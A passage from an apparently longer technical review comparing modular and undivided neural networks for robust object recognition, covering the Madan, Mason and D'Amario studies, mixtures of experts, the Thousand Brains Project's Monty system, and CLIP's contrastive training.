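| Biased-Cars | Rendered street scenes with five car models | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in nine places | 9 × 9 = 81 | 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits in nine sizes | 9 × 9 = 81 | 9 | 54,000 |

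Each dataset forms a grid with a row for every category and a column for every viewpoint. The researchers held out one cell in each row and each column, so the training images covered every category and every viewpoint but none of the held-out pairs. They varied how many of the other cells they used for training, while keeping the total number of images fixed.

The shared design was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers served both tasks before splitting into two output branches. The separate design used a complete ResNet-18 for each task. On new images of familiar pairs, the shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better. On the held-out pairs, the separate networks were much more accurate on all four datasets. Networks that shared only some of their early layers came in between, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell steadily as they shared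 more layers.

The separate design's advantage doesn't come from its extra neurons. On Biased-Cars, two slimmed-down separate networks still did much better on held-out pairs than a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons. The pattern also held for four other types of CNN.

Madan and colleagues explain the difference by what single neurons respond to. A neuron is useful for recognising a Ford Thunderbird from a new angle if it responds more to Thunderbirds than to other cars (selectivity) and responds about equally to them from every angle (invariance). A neuron that is useful for estimating the angle needs the opposite properties. For a category neuron, let a be its average response to its preferred category and b its average response to the others:

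selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, selectivity is 0.6. If the response to the preferred category varies between 0.7 and 0.9 as the car turns, invariance is 0.8 and specialisation is about 0.69. These scores were higher in the separate networks and rose with accuracy on held-out pairs. This is a correlation, but a layer serving both tasks would plausibly have trouble discarding either kind of information.

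In both designs, spreading the same number of training images over more pairs of model and angle lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar pairs and raised it substantially on held-out pairs. Separate networks therefore still need training on many combinations of model and angle. Each network receives the whole image, so it can still use the angle as a clue to the model if the two are correlated in the training data.

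An ordinary inductive bias can be just as important as dividing the task among modules. ResNet-18 ends with a pooling step that summarises its features over all positions. When Madan and colleagues removed this step, the network could no longer recognise digits in held-out positions.

Most comparisons of shared and separate networks test them under conditions similar to those in training. Dobs and colleagues, for example, found that one network could handle faces and objects about as well as two. Madan's results show that the two designs may no longer perform equally well when conditions change, although it is unclear how far these results apply to networks first trained on much larger and more varied data.

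### Corruptions in combination

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but real weather often combines several. Snow can blur a photograph, lower its contrast and scatter white specks over it. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that were either clean or had one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six of these corruptions. The images showed handwritten characters (EMNIST), objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the faces of 388 people (FaceScrub).

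The modular system starts with a classifier that was trained on clean images and then frozen. For each corruption, a few extra layers were trained to fit between two layers of the classifier and turn the features of a corrupted image back into those of the clean original. Each possible position was tried for five epochs, and the one with the best accuracy on familiar corruptions was kept. For a test image with blur and inverted colours, the system switches on the blur module and the inversion module one after the other.

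They compared this with two undivided networks. One was trained on all seven kinds of image. The other was also trained to produce similar features for the same picture under different corruptions, a property researchers call invariance and often recommend for handling new conditions. Both did far better than chance on pairs of corruptions but rarely beat chance on mixtures of five or six, and training for invariance helped only slightly. Lost information can't fully explain these results, because neither undivided network matched its clean-image accuracy on any pair, even colour inversion with rotation, which destroys no information.

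The modular system had the highest average accuracy in every case except pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where the network trained for invariance did slightly better. But Mason and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and chose the "most pedagogical" one for their main results. With another seed, the modular system did much worse on FaceScrub. They attributed this to the positions of the modules, which made little difference on single corruptions but a large one on mixtures. A developer who has only images with single corruptions therefore has no good way to choose the positions.

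The comparison also favours the modular system because it receives a list of the corruptions in each test image, which the undivided networks do not get. A fairer comparison would give an undivided network the same list. The experiment shows that modules can be reused for new mixtures of corruptions when their designer knows what each mixture contains, but a recogniser outdoors would have to work that out from the image.

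Mason and colleagues also tried another kind of module, which repairs the image before it reaches a classifier. Chains of these modules did rather poorly on mixtures of two or three corruptions, but often beat all the other systems on larger mixtures. So the best way to divide the work was not obvious, even with a known list of corruptions.

### Where to divide a network that answers questions

A neural module network answers questions about an image by assembling small networks to suit each question. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", the system first needs a program that finds the green object, finds the 2, and compares their positions. An image encoder turns the picture into features, which a "green" module and a "2" module each process. A "left of" module combines their outputs, and a classifier turns the result into yes or no. The system can rearrange the same modules for a different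 question, so it can in principle answer questions that no training example contained.

In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix studied how finely to divide such a system, and at which stage. Their first dataset contains handwritten digits that vary in identity (10 options), colour (5), size (3) and lighting (3), giving 21 values and 450 combinations. They trained networks on some combinations and tested them with questions about others. They compared three levels of division: one module for everything, one for each group of related tasks (such as all questions about colour), and one for each value (such as green).

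All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the networks with a separate image encoder for each group did best, and the gap between designs reached about 15 percentage points. The least divided network did worst, but the most divided one also scored clearly lower than those divided by group. Dividing only the later stages helped less than dividing the encoder. This fits Madan's explanation, because a shared encoder has to keep the information for every task. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't improve the results, so the finely divided networks' lower scores weren't simply due to a lack of data.

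The researchers then applied the idea to CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of rendered scenes with cubes, cylinders and other solids. In training, cubes come in one set of colours and cylinders in another, and the test swaps the two sets. They gave an existing system eight encoders, for colours, shapes, sizes, materials, counting, spatial relations, logical operations and the whole scene:

| Questions | One shared encoder | One encoder per group |
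|---|---|---|
| All, familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| All, new combinations | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Naming a shape, new combinations | 40% | 52% |
| Naming a colour, new combinations | 60% | 67% |
| Comparing two shapes, new combinations | 89% | 79% |

Separate modules helped with naming shapes and colours, the two factors linked in the training data, but they helped just as much with comparing sizes, raising accuracy from 75% to 88%. Overall, they closed only a small part of the gap between familiar and new combinations, and they made shape comparisons less accurate.

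In another of their tests, which asks about the relative positions of two objects, using more varied images raised accuracy more than using separate modules. When each image contained only those two objects, a system with one shared processing module scored 84% on new pairs, and a system with a separate module for each object and relation scored 88.5%. With five objects in each image, so that many more objects appeared together, the shared-module system scored 99.8% and the modular one 99.96%.

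D'Amario and colleagues chose the groups by hand and supplied the correct program for every question. Madan's modules needed similar help from separate labels for category and viewpoint, and Mason's needed a list of corruptions. Tomotake Sasaki and Xavier Boix worked on all three studies, so the agreement between the studies is less independent than it might seem. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used controlled images and fairly small networks. They show how separate modules can help, but not how much they would add to a current general model.

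### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts learns how to divide a task among its modules, called experts, and which of them to use for each input. The idea dates from 1991, and many of the largest language models now use it. In a vision transformer, the experts are alternative versions of one processing step, and each image patch goes to only a few of them.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the list of numbers for one patch is h. A small set of weights, the router, multiplies h to give each expert a score s. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

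q_i = exp(s_i) ÷ [ exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4) ]

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The layer then runs only the best one or two experts and skips the rest. If it keeps two, the output is

output = 0.64 × E_1(h) + 0.24 × E_2(h)

where E_1 and E_2 are the networks of the chosen experts. Skipping experts is the main attraction for developers, because the model can have a great many weights without using them all for every patch. Any specialisation is a by-product of training.

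Only the chosen experts learn from a given patch, so an expert that is slightly better at the start can get more patches, improve faster and then get even more. In the worst case, called collapse, one expert gets every patch, and a layer with four experts of equal size uses only a quarter of its capacity. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which spreads the patches among the experts but doesn't ensure a sensible division.

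In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie tested how much of the potential benefit of modularity is achieved with learned routing. They made artificial data from a known set of rules and told one modular network which rule applied to each example, so its routing was perfect, while another had to learn the routing. Perfect routing gave a clear advantage over an undivided network, especially when there were many rules. Learned routing gave a much smaller advantage, because the networks overused some modules or mixed several rules in one. The study included tests outside the training distribution, but none used photographs.

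Sparse connections between modules don't ensure specialisation either, as Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found with a pair of small recurrent networks. The pair sees two handwritten digits and has to name the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. An ideal division would give each module one digit, and each would only need to tell the other whether its digit was odd or even. The researchers varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. A standard score for structural modularity then comes out as

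Q = ½ × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

which is 0 for a fully connected pair and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear. At p = 0.1, Q is already 0.41, so a pair can look strongly divided while it still has plenty of connections. To see what each module really did, Béna and Goodman silenced one module at a time, trained new readouts on each module's output, and checked which digit its activity followed. Moderate structural division was not enough to make the modules specialise, and in general only extreme division was. Modules specialised more readily when neurons or connections were scarce and when the environment had features that could be separated. These measures concern who does which job, so they don't show whether specialised modules are more robust.

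### Competition without a router

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, got specialised modules from ordinary networks by making groups of neurons compete. They divided a late layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, the network keeps only the group with the strongest total response active and sets the others to zero, so it needs no separate router.

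To prevent collapse, they added a term to the training objective. If q is an image's set of shares for the four groups, and H is entropy, which is high when the shares are even and zero when one group has everything, the term is

routing loss = average of H(q) over images − H(average q over images)

The loss is low only when each image's shares are concentrated on one group and that group differs between images. With two images and two groups, shares of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a loss of 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. If both images have shares of (1, 0), the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. If both have shares of (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The loss does not use class labels.

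On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the method lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.8%. The information shared between an image's group and its class rose from 0.04 in an ordinary network to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39 with four groups. Related classes, such as different dog breeds, landed in the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, the method was 56.8% accurate, compared with 51.0% for a conventional learned router.

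The evidence that the groups do different jobs is weaker in one of the two layers the researchers examined. Silencing a group in that layer lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0, but an ordinary network showed a gap of 10.6 in the same test. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

These groups divide the classes, with dogs in one and vehicles in another, but the combinatorial argument applies to modules that divide factors such as category and weather. The dog group still has to learn about snow from pictures of dogs in snow, and it may learn less from pictures of snowy cars than an undivided layer would. A snowstorm could also change the responses enough to activate the wrong group. Rossigneux and Haroun's main experiments use ordinary test photographs, so they don't show whether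 this happens.

Some earlier vision results are more encouraging about robustness to changed conditions. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022), Bo Li and co-authors reported that mixture-of-experts vision transformers beat leading methods on tests where image style differs from the training data. In the same year, Joan Puigcerver and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts networks resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. But for the same computation, a mixture of experts has more weights, so neither result shows that specialisation caused the improvement.

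### Modules inside undivided networks

An undivided network may also keep two kinds of information apart. Suppose one neuron's response is a + b and another's is a − b, where a depends on an object's category and b on its style. Both neurons respond to both factors, so neither looks specialised. But adding the responses gives 2a, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2b, so the factors can be separated exactly.

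Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such hidden divisions by looking for a transformation of a layer's responses that puts each of two functions into its own set of coordinates. The strictest version of the transformation can only reorder neurons. A looser version allows rotations, and the loosest allows any linear mixing that stays within set limits and can be undone.

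Saha and colleagues first looked for separate coordinates for separate tasks in recurrent networks that had learned simple cognitive tasks. They measured how selectively removing one set of coordinates damaged one task and spared another. In one type of network, assigning each neuron to one of two tasks and removing all of one task's neurons scored 0.00, which means no usable separation. Removing coordinates after a rotation scored 0.37, and the loosest version of the method scored 0.47. In pretrained vision models, they looked for separate coordinates for a scene's content and its artistic style. They report that content and style occupy separable parts of the representation, even though many of the same neurons contribute to both. To check this, they used one set of coordinates to search for similar pictures and counted how many had the same content or the same style.

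A large general model can therefore contain something close to modules, either because its developers built experts into it or because training separated the information, so it's hard to treat "modular" and "general" as opposites. But like the face filters in Dobs's network, the parts separated by training aren't full modules. Later layers can mix content and style again, so an object's style may still affect the model's answer even if the model stores style separately from the object's category.

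### Who has to know the division

Qian and colleagues also looked for a way to make a network discover the right division by itself. They gave it four inputs and four outputs, with each output depending on just one input. After ordinary training, the network got the answers right but mixed all the inputs in its early layers and separated them later. When the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's response, as it does in V1, the network formed four separate channels.

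The noise works by making unnecessary mixing costly. In a mixed network, irrelevant inputs contribute to each output, and their contributions have to cancel exactly. Noise spoils the cancellation. Qian and colleagues showed that they could get a similar effect without noise, by adding a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = sum over all connections of w² × h²

where h is the response of the sending neuron and w is the weight of the connection. Noise of constant strength didn't produce modules. It amounts to penalising w² alone, and mixing the channels doesn't raise that penalty. Once the network had divided, it also withstood noise in its neurons better than a network trained with the constant-strength penalty.

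However, finding the division took a great deal of data. To discover that an output ignores an input, the network needs examples that lie close together and show what happens when that input changes. If m examples are enough to learn a function of one input, the number needed to discover the division among D inputs grows roughly as

D × m^D

With m = 10 and D = 4, that is 40,000 examples. A learner given the division from the start could manage with about ten, because every example includes a value for all four inputs. A network that has to discover its own modules loses the saving predicted by the combinatorial argument, because it must first be trained on a dense sample of the combinations. This is an estimate for a flexible learner on an artificial task, but experiments with different numbers of inputs showed the same exponential growth.

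The division can help later if the network reuses it on new tasks with less data. Qian and colleagues suggest that brains benefit in this way because evolution produced the division and development builds it in. An engineer can also build in the division by specifying the modules, an approach well suited to factories. If a camera has to inspect ten parts in ten finishes, the engineer knows both factors, can photograph every part and every finish in a variety of pairings, and needs the same two answers each time.

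A camera on a car is a much harder case. Its designers can train separate modules for blur, low contrast and noise, but the system would still need another part to recognise which of these are present in a particular snowstorm. That part would have to work on the same unfamiliar images as the rest of the system.

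## Recognition by repeated modules that move over an object

Monty is an object-recognition system whose recognition modules are copies of one general-purpose unit, so its designers didn't have to decide in advance which module handles category, colour or weather. Each copy tries to recognise whole objects from the small patch of surface its own sensor covers. Movement brings new patches into range, much as someone can identify a mug in a dark cupboard by running a finger over it.

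The non-profit Thousand Brains Project develops Monty, a system named after Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that a circuit repeats across the cortex. Jeff Hawkins, who leads the research behind Monty, builds on this idea in his Thousand Brains Theory, which proposes that each copy of the circuit learns models of complete objects through movement. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) gives the first published measurements of how well such a system recognises objects.

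### Parts and messages

A sensor module receives a zoomed-in patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with a colour and a distance for each pixel. It reduces the patch to a short message about the point at its centre:

message = (x, R, n)

x is the point's location in three dimensions, and R is the orientation of the surface there. The module computes R from the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. n holds other features, such as colour and how sharply the surface curves. All messages use one shared coordinate system.

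Monty's learning modules store models of objects and compare incoming messages with these models. The motor system moves the sensors, and learning modules can send it a target position for a sensor. Because all these parts use the same message format, a developer can add a new kind of sensor without redesigning the learning modules. The learning modules are the repeated part of the design, which also has some specialisation because sensor modules, learning modules and the motor system do different jobs.

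In the 2025 experiments, the researchers supplied each object's name and rotation during training. As the sensor moves across a mug, the learning module adds each movement to the sensor's previous location and stores the new point with its orientation and features. The finished model is a list of these points, and the module needs only one visit to store each. In most experiments, the researchers showed each object in 14 rotations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube.

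### Mug or soup can

Recognition starts with a large set of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on that object and an evidence score. The learning module goes through the stored points of every object it has learned and calculates how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface to line up with the observed one:

R_object = R_observed × R_stored⁻¹

On a flat surface the directions of curvature are undefined, so one stored point produces several possible rotations. The module does not need a list of rotations from training, so Monty can identify rotations that were not in its training.

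When the sensor moves by v, each hypothesis gets a new location:

new location = old location + R_object⁻¹ × v

The module then compares the next message with the stored points near that location. A matching surface orientation raises the evidence and a mismatch lowers it. Other features, including colour, can only raise it. The designers reason that shape usually defines an object, while colour tends to go with it.

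Suppose a red mug stands with its handle on the right, and the sensor starts on the front. The candidates include the same mug turned round and a red soup can with a white band. The scores below are invented, as is the rule that the leader must be 3 points ahead before Monty stops:

| Observation | Mug, handle right | Mug, handle left | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved red wall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
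| Curved red wall, 2 cm higher | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Handle, after a jump to the right | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handle, 1 cm lower | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In the second row, all three hypotheses gain a point for the right shape. The can hypothesis doesn't get the extra half point for colour, because its model has the white band at that height, but it loses no points.

Another stretch of wall would help little, so the learning module looks for a better place. It lays the models of the two leading objects over each other in their supposed positions. For each point i on the leading object it finds the distance to the nearest point j on the other, and it chooses the point where this distance is largest:

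next point = the i with the largest min over j of ‖x_i − x_j‖

If the mug's wall is everywhere within 5 mm of the can's wall and the mug's handle sticks out by 30 mm, the system chooses a point on the handle. This method, called the hypothesis-testing policy, can also distinguish between two rotations of one object. In the simulator, the sensor jumps directly to the chosen point.

After the jump, the correct hypothesis leads by only 2.5 points. One more observation increases the lead to 5, and Monty reports a mug with its handle on the right. If no hypothesis gets far enough ahead, Monty stops after a set number of steps, 500 in some experiments, and reports the leading hypothesis. With a plain bowl, Monty would always reach this limit, because many of the bowl's rotations are indistinguishable. Monty therefore also stops when the leading hypotheses are all about the same object and their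 set of rotations has barely changed for several steps, and it reports those rotations as equivalent.

With more than one learning module, the modules can exchange hypotheses, which the researchers call voting. A vote for "mug" alone would be unreliable, since two sensors might be on mug-like surfaces in an arrangement that no mug has. The sending module therefore shifts each hypothesised location by d, the displacement from its own sensor to the other one:

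location in the vote = own location + R_object⁻¹ × d

Suppose the second sensor is on the handle, 6 cm to the right. The first module's hypothesis of a mug with its handle on the right predicts a point on the handle. The second module already has a hypothesis at that point, so the score of that hypothesis rises. The first module also votes for a soup can, but that vote points to empty space beside the can, so it doesn't raise the score of any hypothesis.

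### Noise, new rotations and changed colour

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects from YCB, a collection made for robotics research. Each object appeared alone.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noise | 88.1% | 6° |
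| New rotations, noise, everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise shifted locations by a standard deviation of 2 mm, tilted orientations by 2 degrees, and disturbed hue and curvature. Training did not include this noise. For objects that Monty reported as symmetric, the error is the distance to the nearest equivalent rotation.

Monty loses little accuracy under new rotations because it calculates an object's rotation instead of recognising it from examples. Turning every object blue lowered accuracy by 15 points. Monty doesn't penalise an object for a colour mismatch, but a colour match adds evidence, so an object that really is blue can gain evidence wrongly. Some YCB objects are also hard to tell apart without their printed surfaces. Monty still identified nearly three-quarters of the recoloured objects, which is strong evidence that it relies on shape. Its evidence scores also grouped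 cutlery together and boxes together, and clearly separated a yellow cup from a mostly yellow sugar box.

The noise results are less reassuring, because the researchers added the noise to the messages after the sensor module had produced them. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*, an undated page of test results, includes a run with noise in the depth image itself. On ten easily distinguished objects in new rotations, Monty scored 100% with noisy messages and 72% with noisy depth, although the depth noise had half the standard deviation of the location noise. The depth noise could tilt the estimated surface direction by more than 70 degrees. The project blames the sensor module and doesn't want the learning module to compensate for such bad input. This is a reasonable way to develop a modular system, since the developers know which part to repair. But the 95.1% measures only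 how well the learning module handles noise, and the complete system may do much worse with a poor camera.

The same page has results from real images, taken with an iPad that records depth. The project built models of 12 objects from 3D scans and tested each object in four views per condition. Of the 48 views in each condition, Monty identified 35 in ordinary conditions (72.9%, compared with 80% in a similar simulation), 21 in bright light, 17 in dim light, 19 when a hand covered part of the object and 21 when a second object stood beside it. The samples are small, a few of the images had faulty depth readings, and each test allowed only one viewpoint and a limited number of steps. Still, accuracy fell by at least 29 points in every difficult condition, which is too much to be due to chance, and these conditions are closer to snow than any in the simulator. Even in simulation, placing other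 objects close to the target lowered accuracy on familiar rotations from 99.3% to 73.6%.

### How much the choice of movement and voting add

Monty can use an eye-like sensor, which stays in one place and tilts at random, or a finger-like one, which follows the surface with a bias toward strongly curved parts such as rims and handles. With the finger-like sensor, adding the hypothesis-testing policy's deliberate jumps raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Most of the benefit therefore comes from following the surface, but the jumps should matter more for pairs like a fork and a spoon, which differ only at one end.

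Leadholm and colleagues tested voting with a grid of sensors that moved together, each with its own learning module. As they added modules, recognition took substantially fewer steps, while accuracy stayed about the same. Some of this speedup may come from the stopping rule rather than voting. Monty stopped as soon as two modules had reached a conclusion, however many modules there were, and the fastest two of eight will usually finish before both modules in a pair do. Running the same grid with voting switched off would separate these effects.

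The project's benchmark figures are also mixed. On ten objects with noise and new rotations, one module needed 36 steps and five voting modules needed 53, and both setups identified every object. On all 77 objects, five modules needed 66 steps and scored 84.4%, while one module needed 149 steps and scored 87.5%. The second comparison somewhat favors the single module, because it used more complete models collected by the finger-like sensor. Voting seems to save steps when there are many possible objects, but none of these results suggests that it makes Monty more robust to noise or new rotations.

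### The comparison with a vision transformer

Leadholm and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million colour photographs, added an input channel for depth and an output for rotation, and trained it further on images of the 77 objects. They also trained a second transformer from scratch. To make the comparison with Monty fairer, they fixed Monty's sensor in one place for each view and switched off its hypothesis-testing policy. All tests used new rotations.

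After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50%, compared with about 30% for the transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views it identified 88%, with a mean rotation error of 46 degrees. A few badly wrong estimates can raise a mean sharply, so this doesn't contradict the small medians above. The pretrained transformer learned to name objects about as efficiently as Monty but was much worse at estimating rotation. With fewer than 32 training rotations per object, the researchers often couldn't find any settings that improved its rotation estimates.

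In a test of continual learning, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another without revisiting earlier ones. Monty lost only a little accuracy as similar objects accumulated. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects because training on each new one changed weights needed to recognize them. Monty avoids this by adding new points to its memory without changing the old ones. It stored about 4 million parameters by the end, compared with the transformer's 86 million, so greater storage doesn't explain its advantage. However, training a classifier on one class at a time is close to the worst way to use it. A fairer comparison would freeze the pretrained network and store its features for each new object, which would also leave old memories intact.

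Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations for training than the pretrained transformer. Nearly all of that gap comes from pretraining, which the researchers estimated as 90 passes through 14 million images. The paper misprints the ratio for the transformer trained from scratch, but its other figures imply about 34,000. Pretraining is done once and also serves other tasks, so the larger ratio is a poor guide to the computation needed to add 77 objects to an existing model. Monty was also more accurate for a given amount of computation during recognition. But the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, and in benchmark runs with 77 objects, noise and new rotations, each recognition took about four minutes.

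The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert*, which announced the paper, claims that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more cautious and says that proving Monty superior to other learning systems was not its main purpose. This caution is justified because Monty starts with exact 3D locations and built-in rules for rotating them, while the transformer had to learn depth and rotation from about 1,000 images, without the usual random distortions of its training data. Monty had handicaps too, since it normally moves around an object and here it couldn't. The comparison shows an advantage for Monty under new rotations, but because the researchers left out noise, it can't show which system would cope better with snow or a bad camera.

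Systems designed to estimate object positions would be a more natural comparison for Monty. BOP, a public benchmark for this task, ranks them by recall, from 0 to 1, on real scenes containing YCB objects. The best listed score for objects absent from training is 0.882, by Nvidia's FoundationPose, and the best for familiar objects is 0.938. These systems also use depth and are told which objects to look for, so their scores aren't comparable with Monty's accuracies. But they show that large learned networks can estimate rotation well when designed for it.

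### Explicit 3D models or modularity?

Monty's robustness to new rotations and noise probably comes from its explicit 3D model. It can't come from repeating the learning module, because Monty can recognise objects in these conditions with only one. The 3D model lets Monty convert an unfamiliar view into familiar coordinates, and it records where features lie relative to one another. If Monty stored features as an unordered list, a few curved red patches would fit a bowl as well as a mug.

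Other designs can have this advantage without Monty's modules. FoundationPose works from a 3D model of each object and has no voting columns. *3D Object Perception Transformer* (2026) argues for building 3D geometry into a transformer, on the grounds that systems that match objects by appearance become unreliable when they use networks trained on everyday web images to recognize industrial parts.

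The division between sensor module and learning module probably does contribute. A learning module receives one point at a time, with no image of the surrounding texture, so it can't pick up the texture shortcuts that ordinary networks learn. Salatiello's information factorization predicts this benefit. The same restriction also prevents a learning module from going back to the pixels when the sensor module gets a surface wrong. To measure the two contributions separately, someone would have to give an undivided network the same 3D points and movements, or give Monty's modules a memory without locations.

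### The case for one repeated module

*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews systems that repeat one general module instead of combining specialists. Its clearest argument for this design is that there are fewer weights to train. N separately trained modules with M weights each have N × M weights in total, while N copies that share their weights have only M. With nine modules of nine weights each, training has to find 9 weights instead of 81.

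Sharing might also improve robustness, because a module that has to work in many positions gets more varied training. Most of the evidence for this comes from robots. In a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, copies of one small controller ran every joint of many simulated bodies, and the same controller also worked on bodies outside the training set. In 2019, Mousavi and colleagues trained a system closer to Monty, in which up to six identical agents look at different parts of a handwritten digit, exchange messages and reach a joint answer.

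Repetition also has drawbacks. Improving a shared module for one role may make it worse at another. Identical modules with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so copies are useless unless something makes them differ, such as sensors in different places. Adding copies does not necessarily help either. An image classifier that Kvalsund and colleagues trained with 225 modules still worked with 676, but no better. Kvalsund and Lepperød acknowledge that the field has little theory to explain when such systems generalise. Kvalsund took part in several of the studies they review.

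Most of this evidence applies only loosely to Monty. Its learning modules share a procedure, but each learns its own object models, so Monty doesn't get the smaller size or more varied training that shared weights provide. According to the review, such modules should bring fewer of the benefits. The review's definition of repetition also covers ResNet, which stacks similar blocks. A vision transformer goes further by applying the same weights to every patch of an image. Repetition alone therefore doesn't distinguish Monty from either network.

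The biological argument is also contested. Kvalsund and Lepperød cite neuroscientists who consider the cortical column a structure without a particular function. *Is Thousand Brains Theory wrong?*, a post on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, objects that columns can't all model every object if damage to the fusiform face area destroys face recognition in particular. A defender could use Cannell's answer that a region's input determines its function, but then an adult brain would contain specialized modules, which Monty doesn't have.

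### Outside tests and later work

There are few independent tests of Monty. Taegeon Park, an undergraduate, tried it on rotated handwritten characters and described the results on the project's forum, in *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*. At first Monty failed on nearly every rotated character, partly because of incorrect settings. After corrections, it handled many rotations but still failed on others, and Park suspected the jagged edges that appear when software rotates thin pen strokes. One of Monty's developers had earlier said the test environment was the likely cause. One set of published results used a different character for each angle, so the effects of angle and character can't be separated. The test is too messy to refute the 2025 figures, but sensitivity to jagged edges would fit the project's own results with noisy depth images.

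Monty also needs its sensor's position. In *Help with space and poses*, on the same forum, DanML asked whether the hardware is supposed to supply such precise positions. The simulator supplies them, but in the iPad tests the project couldn't track the iPad's movements and had to build the object models from separate scans.

*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) makes the opposite criticism of Monty, that it is less brain-like than the theory behind it. Monty stores what it found at each location but not the order of its findings, and the paper proposes adding that order through simulated nerve impulses. This might help with objects that are hard to distinguish by shape. It could also make recognition depend on the route, whereas Monty can currently recognise a mug along a path it has never taken.

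The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists later work on robots, ultrasound and compositional models. Compositional models represent an object as an arrangement of other objects. A mug with a logo could combine a model of the mug with a model of the logo. Such models might extend Monty's robustness from new rotations to new combinations of familiar parts. According to the project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, the team was still discussing in January 2026 whether to write a paper on them or spend the time developing Monty further.

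## General vision models trained on web-scale data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to recognise objects from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. It has no 3D model, copy of the retina or separate modules for category and viewpoint. Many later systems use CLIP or its training method, so it is a good test of whether varied data can replace built-in visual structure. The best general models now identify objects more accurately than people do under some strange distortions. It is hard to say how much of this accuracy comes from generalisation, because the training data already contain so many conditions.

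### Learning to match images with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained two networks together. An image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The program rescales both vectors to length 1 and uses the cosine of the angle between them to measure how well the picture and caption match. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

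In each training step, the program takes a batch of N images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. That gives N similarities for true pairs and N² − N for mismatched ones. If u_i is the vector of image i and v_j the vector of caption j, their score is

s_ij = (u_i · v_j) ÷ τ

where τ, the temperature, is a number that starts at 0.07 and changes during training. A small τ exaggerates the differences between similarities. The loss for image i is

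image loss = −log( exp(s_ii) ÷ [ exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN) ] )

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. The text loss instead uses the probability of the correct image for each caption. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two losses.

Suppose a batch contains only two captioned photographs, one of a dog and one of a boat. If the dog photograph has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the boat's, the scores are 4.3 and 2.9. The model gives the right caption a probability of 81%, and the loss is 0.21. If training moves the cosines to 0.4 and 0.1, the probability rises to 98.6% and the loss falls to 0.014. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion comparisons. In a batch that size, many of the wrong captions are nearly right.

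Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write out each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes about 12 times more slowly than a network that only had to pick the right caption.

CLIP classifies a photograph by encoding a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

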